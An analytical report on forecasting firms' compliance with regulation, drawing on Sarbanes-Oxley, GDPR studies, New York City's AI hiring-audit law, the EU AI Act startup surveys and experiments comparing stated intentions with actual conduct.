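Forecasts were too low for the cost of complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. In 2003 the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), estimated an average of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding auditors' fees for their opinions. In the summer of 2004, Financial Executives International, an association of senior finance managers, surveyed its members, who expected to pay an average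 of $3.14 million in the first year. By the following spring, with most of the work done, they reported an average of $4.36 million, 39% more.

The SEC figure and the members' figures are not comparable, because the SEC averaged over thousands of small companies and the association's members were large, with average revenue of around $5 billion. The gap between the members' own two answers is more informative. Companies that wanted a lighter rule had a reason to exaggerate in 2004, yet their forecast still fell short. (They also had a reason to exaggerate in 2005, and nobody checked the answers against their accounts.)

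The work was new to the companies, and how much of it they had to do depended on their auditors. Regulators had approved the standard for auditors' tests of internal controls only in June 2004. Later surveys by the association showed that costs fell as companies and auditors gained experience.

An AI audit resembles this case more than it resembles a new paint formula. Companies will have to pay outside auditors whose methods they do not yet know and whose profession is only starting to form. A manager asked today what such an audit will cost could easily guess too low for the first year and too high for the fifth, so researchers should ask about the two years separately.

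### What the GDPR changed

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 25, 2018, giving companies two years to prepare. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. It covers any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based and whatever its size.

The economist Jiménez Hernández cites survey-based cost estimates of about €1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and more than €70 million for large organisations. The EU usually counts a firm as medium-sized only if its revenue is at most €50 million. For a firm at that limit, €1.7 million would be 3.4% of a year's revenue.

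Firms' behaviour after the GDPR suggests a smaller cost for the typical firm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses cloud computing records to compare firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States before and after the regulation. EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data with computing power, and calculated that a 22% rise in the price of data would have led to cuts of this size. Because data make up a small part of firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

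These estimates measure different things. Demirer and colleagues infer the cost from how much less data firms used, so expenses that do not depend on the amount of data, such as a lawyer's fee for rewriting a privacy policy, barely affect their estimate. Survey respondents may have counted such expenses in full, along with projects they would have carried out anyway. The more useful finding for a regulator is that a fairly cheap rule changed behaviour a great deal. A questionnaire about compliance costs alone would have missed the 26% fall in storage.

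#### Websites and their suppliers

The GDPR also changed which companies firms bought from. Websites use outside technology vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and many of these vendors collect personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading sites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

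In an earlier working paper, Johnson and colleagues report that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. This fits the evidence on inspections, since firms seem to have kept their changes where they expected somebody to check. A researcher who measured vendor use in June would therefore have reached a different conclusion about the law than one who measured it in December.

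A survey that asks each company whether it will comply cannot detect a shift toward larger suppliers. Every company could truthfully answer yes while dropping a small supplier, and none would see their combined effect on the market. An AI rule could have the same effect if companies responded by buying models only from large developers with ready-made documentation. Researchers could ask about this by including "switch to a larger supplier" among the possible responses.

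#### Apps that closed and apps that nobody built

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps probably included some that many people would have used.

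They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares cannot confirm or refute the loss of a third of all apps, because one developer may own many apps and because the survey missed developers who had gone out of business. No survey before 2018 could have reached the people who would have started developing apps in 2019 without the new rules. A questionnaire on an AI rule will likewise miss companies that the rule discourages from forming.

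Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that many of the app "exits" attributed to the GDPR were Google's removals, not developers' decisions. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at about the same time, and the store had lost about half a million apps by the end of April 2018, weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store saw no comparable drop in 2018. Kollnig and Binns accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but they argue that nobody can separate its effect from that of Google's removals without data that only Google holds.

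This objection weakens the estimate of exits more than the estimate of entry. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which a clean-up at Google cannot explain, though a worldwide slowdown in app development could. There is also no obvious comparison group of apps outside the law's reach, because an app made in Brazil falls under the GDPR if people in the EU use it.

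It is unclear whether the surviving apps became much more private. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requested less sensitive information after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) studied nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found limited change in third-party tracking. If this result and the estimate of exits are both right, the GDPR changed the number of apps more than it changed their conduct, but a survey about compliance would have focused on conduct.

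### Staying under a threshold

Firms can also avoid a rule by staying too small for it to apply. In France, many labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of French firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the laws cost affected firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

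The American rules on internal controls had a similar threshold. Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors got several extra years to comply. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies tried to stay below that threshold, for example by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders.

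Executives of a French firm with 49 employees could truthfully say in a survey that rules starting at 50 employees do not affect them, even though those rules may be why they have not hired one more person. Researchers usually address this by estimating how many firms there would be at each size if the numbers changed smoothly, then measuring the excess just below the threshold and the shortage above it. This method cannot distinguish firms that limit their headcount from firms that misreport it, because both produce the same excess in the records.

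The Illinois audit duty also has thresholds, for revenue and for training operations. A developer is unlikely to turn away customers to keep its revenue low, but it can plan a training run that stops just short of 10²⁶ operations. There are too few developers for the distribution of training-run sizes to reveal this. Researchers could instead use a vignette to ask engineers how they would plan a run that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, telling a random half that the audit duty starts at 10²⁶ and the rest that it starts at 10²⁷. Engineers can probably answer a technical question about a described case better than a question about whether their company intends to avoid the law.

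### Announcements, delays and comparison groups

Field studies record real behaviour, but their estimates depend on the baseline period. Entry of new apps was already falling before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, as would be expected if developers anticipated the law and did not want to build products that would soon cost more to run. Suppose entry fell from 200,000 apps a quarter to 150,000 in the months before a law applied, and to 100,000 afterwards. Comparing the quarters just before and just after would show a fall of a third, but entry would have fallen by half since developers first expected the law. An earlier baseline would include the whole fall, but it would also give other changes more time to affect the result.

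Delays in collecting data can make a number appear to fall when it hasn't. Janßen and colleagues found apps by following Google's suggestions of similar ones, so they found only 44% of apps in the quarter they launched and many of the rest much later. This made recent quarters appear to have fewer launches than they did. They corrected for this by counting, for every quarter, only the apps they had found within the same number of months after launch. A regulator that counts audit reports shortly after a deadline will have a similar problem if some companies file late.

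The GDPR may have affected the comparison group too. Some American firms in the cloud computing study presumably had customers in the EU and had to follow the law. If it led the American firms to store 5% less data, a 26% gap between the two groups would mean that EU firms had cut storage by about 30% (1 − 0.74 × 0.95). Researchers also cannot tell from cloud records whether a firm deleted a file or moved it to its own servers.

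Websites returned to their old vendors within months, but the privacy law's effect on firms' cloud use kept growing. NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements*, which summarizes work by Demirer and colleagues, charts a steady decline that reached about 35% seven quarters after the law applied. The US managers who said in 2019 that they would use AI in fewer processes were asked about a single year, which would have been too short to capture a response like this one.

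## What firms have done under the first AI rules

Most rules written specifically for AI are too recent to have produced any behaviour to measure. The longest record comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

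The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the result.

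### What 155 students could find

The researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for these documents as a job applicant would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers randomly drew the 391 employers from a list of 511.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
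|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers published both documents. This is consistent with an earlier search reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*, in which the trade journalist Fleischer-Black found five companies' results soon after the law took effect.

The 5% is probably higher than the share among New York employers generally, because the list of 511 included employers that the researchers had already identified in a pilot search for audit reports. Other features of the study push the figure down. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply. Reports were also hard to find. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check the results and learned of two more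 reports from the replies.

### Why a missing report is ambiguous

The data do not show that 95% of employers ignored the law, because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to publish one. The researchers call this problem "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing report. The right-hand column applies the city's rules to each.

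| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has judged that the law does not cover it | Only if the judgement is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes |
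| It sends notices by email or post | Not as far as the notice goes, but the audit summary must still be public |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The third explanation is that the city's rules largely leave employers to decide whether their tools are covered. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for the interview and work experience, so it must have the program audited every year. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it does not. The first company could therefore take itself outside the law by swapping the weights of the score and the interview,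 without changing the software. The research institute Data & Society had warned the city, in *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that the draft rule defined the tools too narrowly.

Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said that New York City's law on automated hiring tools did not apply to them. One company that uses such tools elsewhere said that, to comply, it had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Another employer published an audit report with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

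The compliance rate depends on how many employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 (5.2%) published a report. If half of the 267 used a covered tool, only about 10% of those covered complied. If a tenth did, about 52% complied. If the replies to Consumer Reports were typical, with 3 of 26 employers regarding themselves as covered, the rate would be about 45%, but employers with something to hide were probably less likely to reply.

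### Good results are easier to publish

Employers may also choose which results the public sees. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audit reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

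A lawyer could recommend withholding an audit result even to a client with no wish to discriminate. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the person bringing it. An employer therefore has to decide whether the rule applies, whether to commission the audit and whether to publish the result. Employers that never published a report could all truthfully answer "yes" to a survey that asks only whether they would commission an audit.

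### Two years of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration that passed the law had given the agency no new resources for it. The agency had not received many complaints and took what she called an education-first approach.

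In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work on the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. This gap shows that the city's single finding was a poor measure of employers' compliance. It does not show that half of the companies broke the law, because the 17 are not proven violations and some may concern the same company.

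According to DLA Piper, the city reviewed audits that companies had posted. If so, the review could catch an employer that posted a flawed report but not one that posted nothing. Publishing was then riskier than not publishing for any company unsure whether the rules covered it.

Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report, says that the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period. One reason was that the city's telephone hotline misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls on the subject. But even if the hotline also misdirected three-quarters of real callers, two complaints would mean only about eight attempts in two years, so misdirected calls can't be the whole explanation. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and they cannot report a missing notice if they don't know the employer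 owed them one.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency didn't consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether a tool was covered. So employers' decisions about which tools were covered went largely unreviewed.

### A different regulator in 2026

The text of Local Law 144 has not changed since 2023, but the agency that enforces it has. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has increased the agency's budget and staff, that a new division does research and data analysis, and that algorithmic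 decision-making is among its early concerns. The firm advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools now.

However, the agency's first initiatives targeted hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions rather than hiring software, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. A council member has proposed an office of AI oversight inside the agency, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how AI tools affect employees.

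All this changes the calculation an employer makes when deciding whether a tool is covered. A company that saw a 1% chance of paying the theoretical maximum fine in a year faced an expected penalty of about $5,500. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected penalty is about $110,000. Some employers that judged their software to be outside the law in 2023 may now reconsider. The 5% publication rate therefore comes from a period of almost no enforcement, and an official elsewhere who uses it as a forecast would be assuming that enforcement there will be just as weak.

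Other states are still deciding which uses of AI their rules will cover. Colorado's attorney general has asked for comments on when a tool "materially influence[s]" a decision, because that phrase will determine who has duties under rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, as Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains. Connecticut will require notices but no bias audits from October 2027, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and will apply a similar test of influence. Officials can try out the wording of such a test cheaply in advance, which is true of few other parts of an AI rule. Researchers could show human resources managers the same hiring process under randomly chosen definitions and ask whether the rule covers it. If managers who read the same definition disagree about the same process, that definition will produce null compliance wherever outsiders have to rely on published reports.

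### How solid the European 16% is

The EU's AI Act applies to far more companies than Local Law 144, and the most quoted forecast of their response is still the 2022 finding that 16% of startups would consider stopping AI development or leaving the EU. That figure is uncertain, because the summary of appliedAI's report gives 16% but the page with the results gives "around 12%".

One possible reason for the difference is that startups could tick several answers, and 113 startups ticked 142. Eighteen answers would be 16% of the startups and 13% of the answers. But then the share who expected the Act to slow them down should also differ between the two pages, by more than ten points, and it is 50% on one and 51% on the other. The results page also says that about 16% expected a positive impact, so the 16% in the summary may be that figure, copied by mistake. Under either explanation, some startups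 may have ticked both stopping and relocating, so there may be fewer companies than answers.

The questionnaire's two options, "We will stop developing AI solutions" and "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU", also left out the word "consider". A mildly worried founder had to choose one of these firm statements or neither. The question gave no date and did not ask how likely the step was or whether the company had been thinking of moving anyway. Without that last answer, even a perfect count of departures would not show how many the Act had caused.

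The survey's cost figures have a different weakness, because the questionnaire printed the European Commission's own estimates, €159,000 to about €330,000, directly above the question. Half of those who gave an estimate put the cost of compliance between €160,000 and €330,000, and appliedAI presented this as agreement with the Commission. But people who have no idea of a cost tend to stay close to a number they have just read. Of the 113 startups, 63 answered the question, and one French company wrote that it could not estimate the cost because it had four employees and nobody responsible for quality. An experiment could have measured the influence of the printed figures by leaving them out for a random half of the startups.

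The questionnaire for venture capital funds also included preliminary figures, with about 38% of startups expecting to be high-risk and another 17% possibly high-risk. The final report gave slightly lower figures, 33% for the first group and up to 50% for both together. Of the 15 funds, 73% predicted that the Act would make European startups less competitive, partly in reaction to the preliminary figures.

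### What startups and investors reported doing

The same report includes a few accounts of decisions, which differ from the options in the questionnaire. One investor wrote that the fund had moved its first significant high-risk AI startup to the United States because of the risk of such regulation. Another advised founders to create an American parent company to hold their intellectual property. In either case, the engineers may stay in Europe while the legal owner moves, so the relocation would appear in company registers but not in employment data.

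A healthcare startup developing software to predict dangerous pressure in the brains of intensive-care patients was seriously considering giving up such high-risk projects for music and other creative work. The questionnaire did not offer this option. The company would neither close nor leave, so it would not count towards the 16%, although patients would lose the product. The founder also blamed earlier rules. Certification as a medical device would cost €300,000 to €400,000, with a wait of about 12 months, and the company had already dropped a project to forecast hospitals' demand for blood because data protection officers had no way to give it the training data. Anyone counting products abandoned after the AI Act would have to separate its effect from that of these older laws.

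CCCE's survey of startups in Central and Eastern Europe about EU data rules allows a rough comparison between considering a step and taking one. It found that 27.3% had considered avoiding the EU market and 4.5% had had to delay entering it, though delay is a milder step than avoidance. These percentages, like the others in the same passage, match a sample of 22, with six startups in the first group and one in the second. If the sample was that small, the margin of error is very large. Some respondents also said the rules had been the final push for relocating, which suggests they had other reasons to go. That is a more believable account of how companies leave than a single law driving out one in eight.

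Researchers can use data on relocation, investment, product launches and adoption to test different parts of the forecast, but they first have to define "leaving". Registers show a change of parent company within weeks. Lost investment is harder to trace, because a fund that avoids high-risk startups may put the same money into low-risk ones in the same city, as the investors in the survey expected to do. A delayed launch in Europe is visible if the product is on sale elsewhere, but the blood-forecasting tool was never on sale anywhere, so no public record would show its absence.

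### When firms expect a delay

Forecasts of compliance also depend on whether firms believe the deadline will hold. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. After the EU adopted the Act, Deloitte reported on a survey of companies and warned that nobody could expect a postponement. About a third of the companies felt well equipped to meet the requirements, and just under a fifth felt badly prepared. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

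A company that suspects this will happen can save money by waiting. Suppose that it would cost €200,000 to prepare now. If the company waits and the date holds, it must rush and pay €300,000. If the date moves, it can prepare later with better guidance and standard tools for €150,000. With p as the chance of a postponement, the expected cost of waiting is

300,000 × (1 − p) + 150,000 × p = 300,000 − 150,000p,

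which is less than €200,000 when p is above two-thirds. A company that puts the chance at 50% starts work, and one that puts it at 80% does not. Neither has changed its view of the rule or its willingness to comply.

Expecting a delay can also help cause one. If many companies wait, few are ready as the date approaches, which becomes an argument for postponing the rule. Employers in New York City faced similar uncertainty, since the city delayed Local Law 144 twice before enforcing it. In Illinois, a duty to tell employees about AI in employment decisions took effect in January 2026, but the state had still not settled what the notice must contain, and by June it had postponed its rules on the notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

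The survey question "Will your company be ready by August 2026?" combines two questions, whether the company will be prepared and whether lawmakers will keep the deadline. Researchers could ask respondents what date they expect. They could also tell a random half that the date is final and the rest that lawmakers are discussing a delay. The difference would estimate how much announcing a postponement reduces preparation, which a legislature should know before announcing one.

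### The largest developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so officials can look at what each one signs and publishes instead of surveying a sample. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta said it would not, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

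Refusing to sign is not a violation, since a developer may show compliance by other means. A missing signature is therefore ambiguous, much like a missing audit report in New York. A survey vignette that asked "Would your company sign?" would have forced xAI to answer yes or no, though it accepted some chapters and not others. A conjoint experiment on such a code should vary the chapters separately and let respondents accept some of them.

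California's SB 53 removes part of the ambiguity. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and a report with each new model. Like the Illinois audit act, it identifies these developers by revenue and by the computing power used in training. A company cannot leave the law's scope by changing the weight it gives a score, so if a company known to be above the thresholds has not published a framework, that is evidence of a violation. Outsiders still have to estimate computing power when developers do not disclose it. A published framework also does not show whether engineers follow it when a launch is late.

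The next observable test will come by December 31, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by that date, according to a White House announcement that Reuters reported on December 3. The commitments are voluntary and carry out an accord that companies signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so they will choose auditors before they know all the standards that will apply.

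Officials can easily check whether each company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but this is a weak measure of conduct. A company can meet the deadline with a short contract that gives the auditor no access to unreleased models. Officials would learn more by asking all six companies now for the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the systems the auditor may examine and who will see the report. Comparing those answers with the contracts would show how closely each company's stated plans match what it does a few weeks later.

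### Questions the surveys left out

Lee and colleagues, who ran an experiment with American managers, and appliedAI did not ask respondents what they would do to avoid falling under a rule. AppliedAI asked startups to classify their main product, but not whether they would redesign, re-describe or restrict it to get a different classification. In New York, a firm can lawfully respond by changing the weight of a score or switching a tool off for one city, but to an outsider either response looks the same as ignoring the law. A questionnaire could list these responses beside "comply" and "withdraw the product", and ask who in the company would choose.

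A separate experiment could test whether an audit's result affects the decision to publish it. Researchers could tell in-house lawyers that an audit of their company's hiring tool had produced an impact ratio of either 0.95 or 0.70, chosen at random, and ask whether they would advise posting the summary. If 80% would advise posting the good result and 60% the bad one, about 82 lawyers per version would be enough to detect the difference in four studies out of five. Some would hesitate to admit they would advise breaking the law, so the true gap is probably larger than the survey would show. Even an underestimate would help a legislature decide whether companies should post their own results or send every audit to a public register.

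Researchers can easily check some of these answers. If an employer says it would publish an audit, they can look for the report on its website a year later. If the survey also asked whether the company uses a covered tool and how much weight it gives to the score, researchers could rule out some of the seven possible explanations for a missing report. Companies would have to let researchers link their answers to their names, and those that agreed would probably have the least to hide.

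## Turning a survey estimate into a forecast about an AI rule

Checks like these take a year or more, and a legislature usually wants a forecast before it votes, so it has to work from survey estimates. Egami and Hartman distinguish between generalising the size of an effect ("the rule will cut AI use by 3%") and generalising only its sign ("the rule will cut AI use"). A legislature needs the size to weigh costs against benefits. If it only needs to know whether a duty would discourage or encourage AI use, the sign is enough, and generalising the sign requires weaker assumptions.

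### Size and sign

To predict the size of a real rule's effect from a survey estimate, researchers need the survey's firms, rule text, outcome and setting to match the real ones, or they need to correct for the differences. They can correct for a different setting only if they have measured the factors that make the effect vary between settings, such as the number of inspectors.

Besides reweighting the sample, researchers can estimate the effect for each kind of firm and average the results in the proportions of the target group. A "doubly robust" estimate combines the two methods and stays accurate if either the weights or the estimated effects are right. None of these methods corrects for a difference between the effect on survey answers and the effect on conduct.

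To generalise the sign of an effect, researchers deliberately vary the respondents, wording, outcomes or settings and check whether the sign stays the same. If it does, the sign also holds in an unstudied case where the effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. Egami and Hartman call this condition the range assumption and illustrate it with an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear deters political dissent. The researcher could not safely observe risky protest, so she used outcomes that ranged from hypothetical questions to wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. The assumption would fail if fear affected risky protest less than it affected any of these outcomes.

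Not every version has to give a significant result. Researchers can test whether the effect has the expected sign in at least r of K versions. They calculate a one-sided p-value for each version, which is the chance of an estimate at least this far in the expected direction if the true effect were zero. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and adjust them:

adjusted p(1) = K × p(1)

adjusted p(r) = the larger of (K − r + 1) × p(r) and adjusted p(r − 1).

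The 2019 experiment with American managers can serve as a worked example because all four of its texts about regulation reduced planned AI use. These p-values come from its published estimates and standard errors.

| Text | One-sided p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 0.0066 | 4 | 0.026 |
| Data privacy | 0.0139 | 3 | 0.042 |
| General law | 0.0172 | 2 | 0.042 (0.034, raised to match the row above) |
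| Agency rules | 0.0594 | 1 | 0.059 |

At the 5% significance level, at least three of the four texts reduced planned AI use. The method is valid even though all four texts were compared with the same control group, because it allows for any dependence between the estimates.

The test suggests only that other warnings about the law would also have lowered managers' stated plans, because the researchers varied the wording but asked the same kind of manager the same questions in the same month. Using the result to forecast what managers will do would mean assuming that the real cut lies between the smallest and largest estimates, 0.39 and 0.62 processes, which would rule out a real cut of 0.1.

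Running an experiment in several settings can show where an effect weakens. Egami and Hartman reanalysed four survey experiments that Bisgaard ran in the United States and Denmark to test the theory that party loyalty affects whether voters credit or blame the government for economic news. After adjustment, 11 of 12 estimates for opposition supporters supported the theory, compared with 8 of 12 for supporters of the governing party. Most of the exceptions in the second group came from Denmark.

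For an AI rule, researchers could survey firms in one state with an active regulator and one without, and show half of the managers the law's name. They could also let managers take a small real step, such as booking a paid preliminary audit. If the rule lowers planned AI use in every group but does not change who books the audit, the official has learned that the direction of the effect on stated plans is the same across these groups, but still doesn't know the direction of the effect on what firms do.

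### A forecast with invented inputs

Forecasting the size of a rule's effect requires a figure for each step between the survey answer and what firms do. In the example below, the 16% cut in planned AI use comes from the 2019 experiment, and the other inputs are invented. Suppose a rule covers 40% of firms and half of those judge themselves covered, since firms may classify themselves out of a rule, as employers in New York did. Suppose also that firms then carry out between 30% and 100% of the change they stated.

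forecast cut = 16% × 0.40 × 0.50 × (0.30 to 1.00) = 0.96% to 3.2%

The forecast is a cut of about 1% to 3.2%. Coverage alone reduces the 16% to 3.2%, even if every manager answered honestly and did what they said.

This range comes from varying only the share of the change that firms carry out, but the other inputs are uncertain too. The table starts from inputs of 16%, 40%, 50% and 65%, which together give a forecast of 2.1%, and varies one at a time.

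| Input | Low to high | Forecast cut |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cut (the survey's 95% confidence interval) | 1% to 31% | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| Share of the stated change carried out | 30% to 100% | 1.0% to 3.2% |
| Covered firms that judge themselves covered | 25% to 75% | 1.0% to 3.1% |
| Firms the rule covers | 30% to 50% | 1.6% to 2.6% |

Sampling error is now the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. If the share carried out is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 100%, combining that uncertainty with the sampling error gives a rough 95% range from a 0.3% rise in AI use to a 4.5% cut. A survey four times as large would halve the sampling error. The main uncertainty would then be about the share carried out, and surveying even more people could not reduce it.

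The formula also gives all firms equal weight. If the covered 40% of firms account for 70% of AI use, the forecast rises to between 1.7% and 5.6%. Another assumption is that firms outside the rule change nothing, but in 2019 a reminder of existing law made managers cut their plans. If the remaining 80% of firms made 5% of the stated cut out of caution, they would add about 0.6 points to the forecast.

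Even the range from 30% to 100% is optimistic, because using any ratio between 0 and 1 means assuming that the survey has the direction right. In the German hiring study, employers slightly favoured college dropouts in the field but rated them lower in the survey, though the field difference may be due to chance. Practitioners can also get the direction wrong in their forecasts. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on their own projects with the AI tools of early 2025. They had forecast that the tools would make them 20–24% faster, but they took 19% longer with them.

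The response to an AI rule could reverse in the same way. Managers who read about a new duty may say they will use less AI, then use more once it is clear what the law permits. The ratio would then be negative. It can also exceed 1 if the survey understates the response, as it may have done in the experiment with misdirected emails. With ratios from −0.5 to 1.2, the forecast runs from a 1.6% rise in AI use to a 3.8% cut. An official without evidence on the direction of the response should publish that wider range.

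### Watching managers do the work

Researchers can study conduct by giving respondents a task and recording how they do it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them reviewed documents containing deliberate errors, and the researchers analysed 813 after an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets. A computer assigned each manager to read that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were identical, so any systematic difference in the reviews came from the label.

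On average, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. But the results differed among the 23% of surveyed managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. In this group, managers who reviewed an "AI employee's" work scored about 0.07 (16%) lower than those who reviewed an AI tool's. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review.

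The subgroup result is fragile because, if 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the group, there were only about 60 of them per label. Press accounts don't all make this limit clear. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, wrote that differences between the groups were mostly insignificant. But HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* begins by saying that managers review an AI's work less carefully once they think of it as a coworker, as if this applied to all managers.

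A forecast can also adjust for the mix of firms. The estimated effect on the score was −0.069 in organisations with AI agents on their charts and +0.015 in the others. Weighting these effects by each group's share gives 0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015 = −0.004, the overall effect Wiles and colleagues found. If 60% of organisations put AI agents on their charts, the same calculation would give −0.035. This forecast assumes that later adopters would react like the first ones, which they may not.

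Several AI laws require people to oversee AI systems. Nearly every manager would tell a researcher that they check AI output carefully, but researchers can observe whether they do by giving them a task. Wiles and colleagues also found that 98% of the control group asked for an extra review when it was free, but 45% did when they lost money for requesting one they didn't need. A survey question about intentions is like the free review, because respondents lose nothing by saying they would check.

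Researchers studying an audit duty could give compliance officers a product file and a draft rule, then count how many of the required records they find in 20 minutes. Unlike a question about willingness, this task would measure whether people can comply, though not whether their employers would give them the time.

### Following the same firms in company records

*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2018) linked firms' survey answers to what they did. The Bank of Italy surveys about 1,000 firms with at least 50 employees every quarter. From late 2012, it told a random two-thirds of them the latest inflation rate just before asking what they expected inflation to be, and gave the other third no figure. The researchers matched the firms to payroll, bank credit and company accounts data, and found nearly 85% of them in the payroll records.

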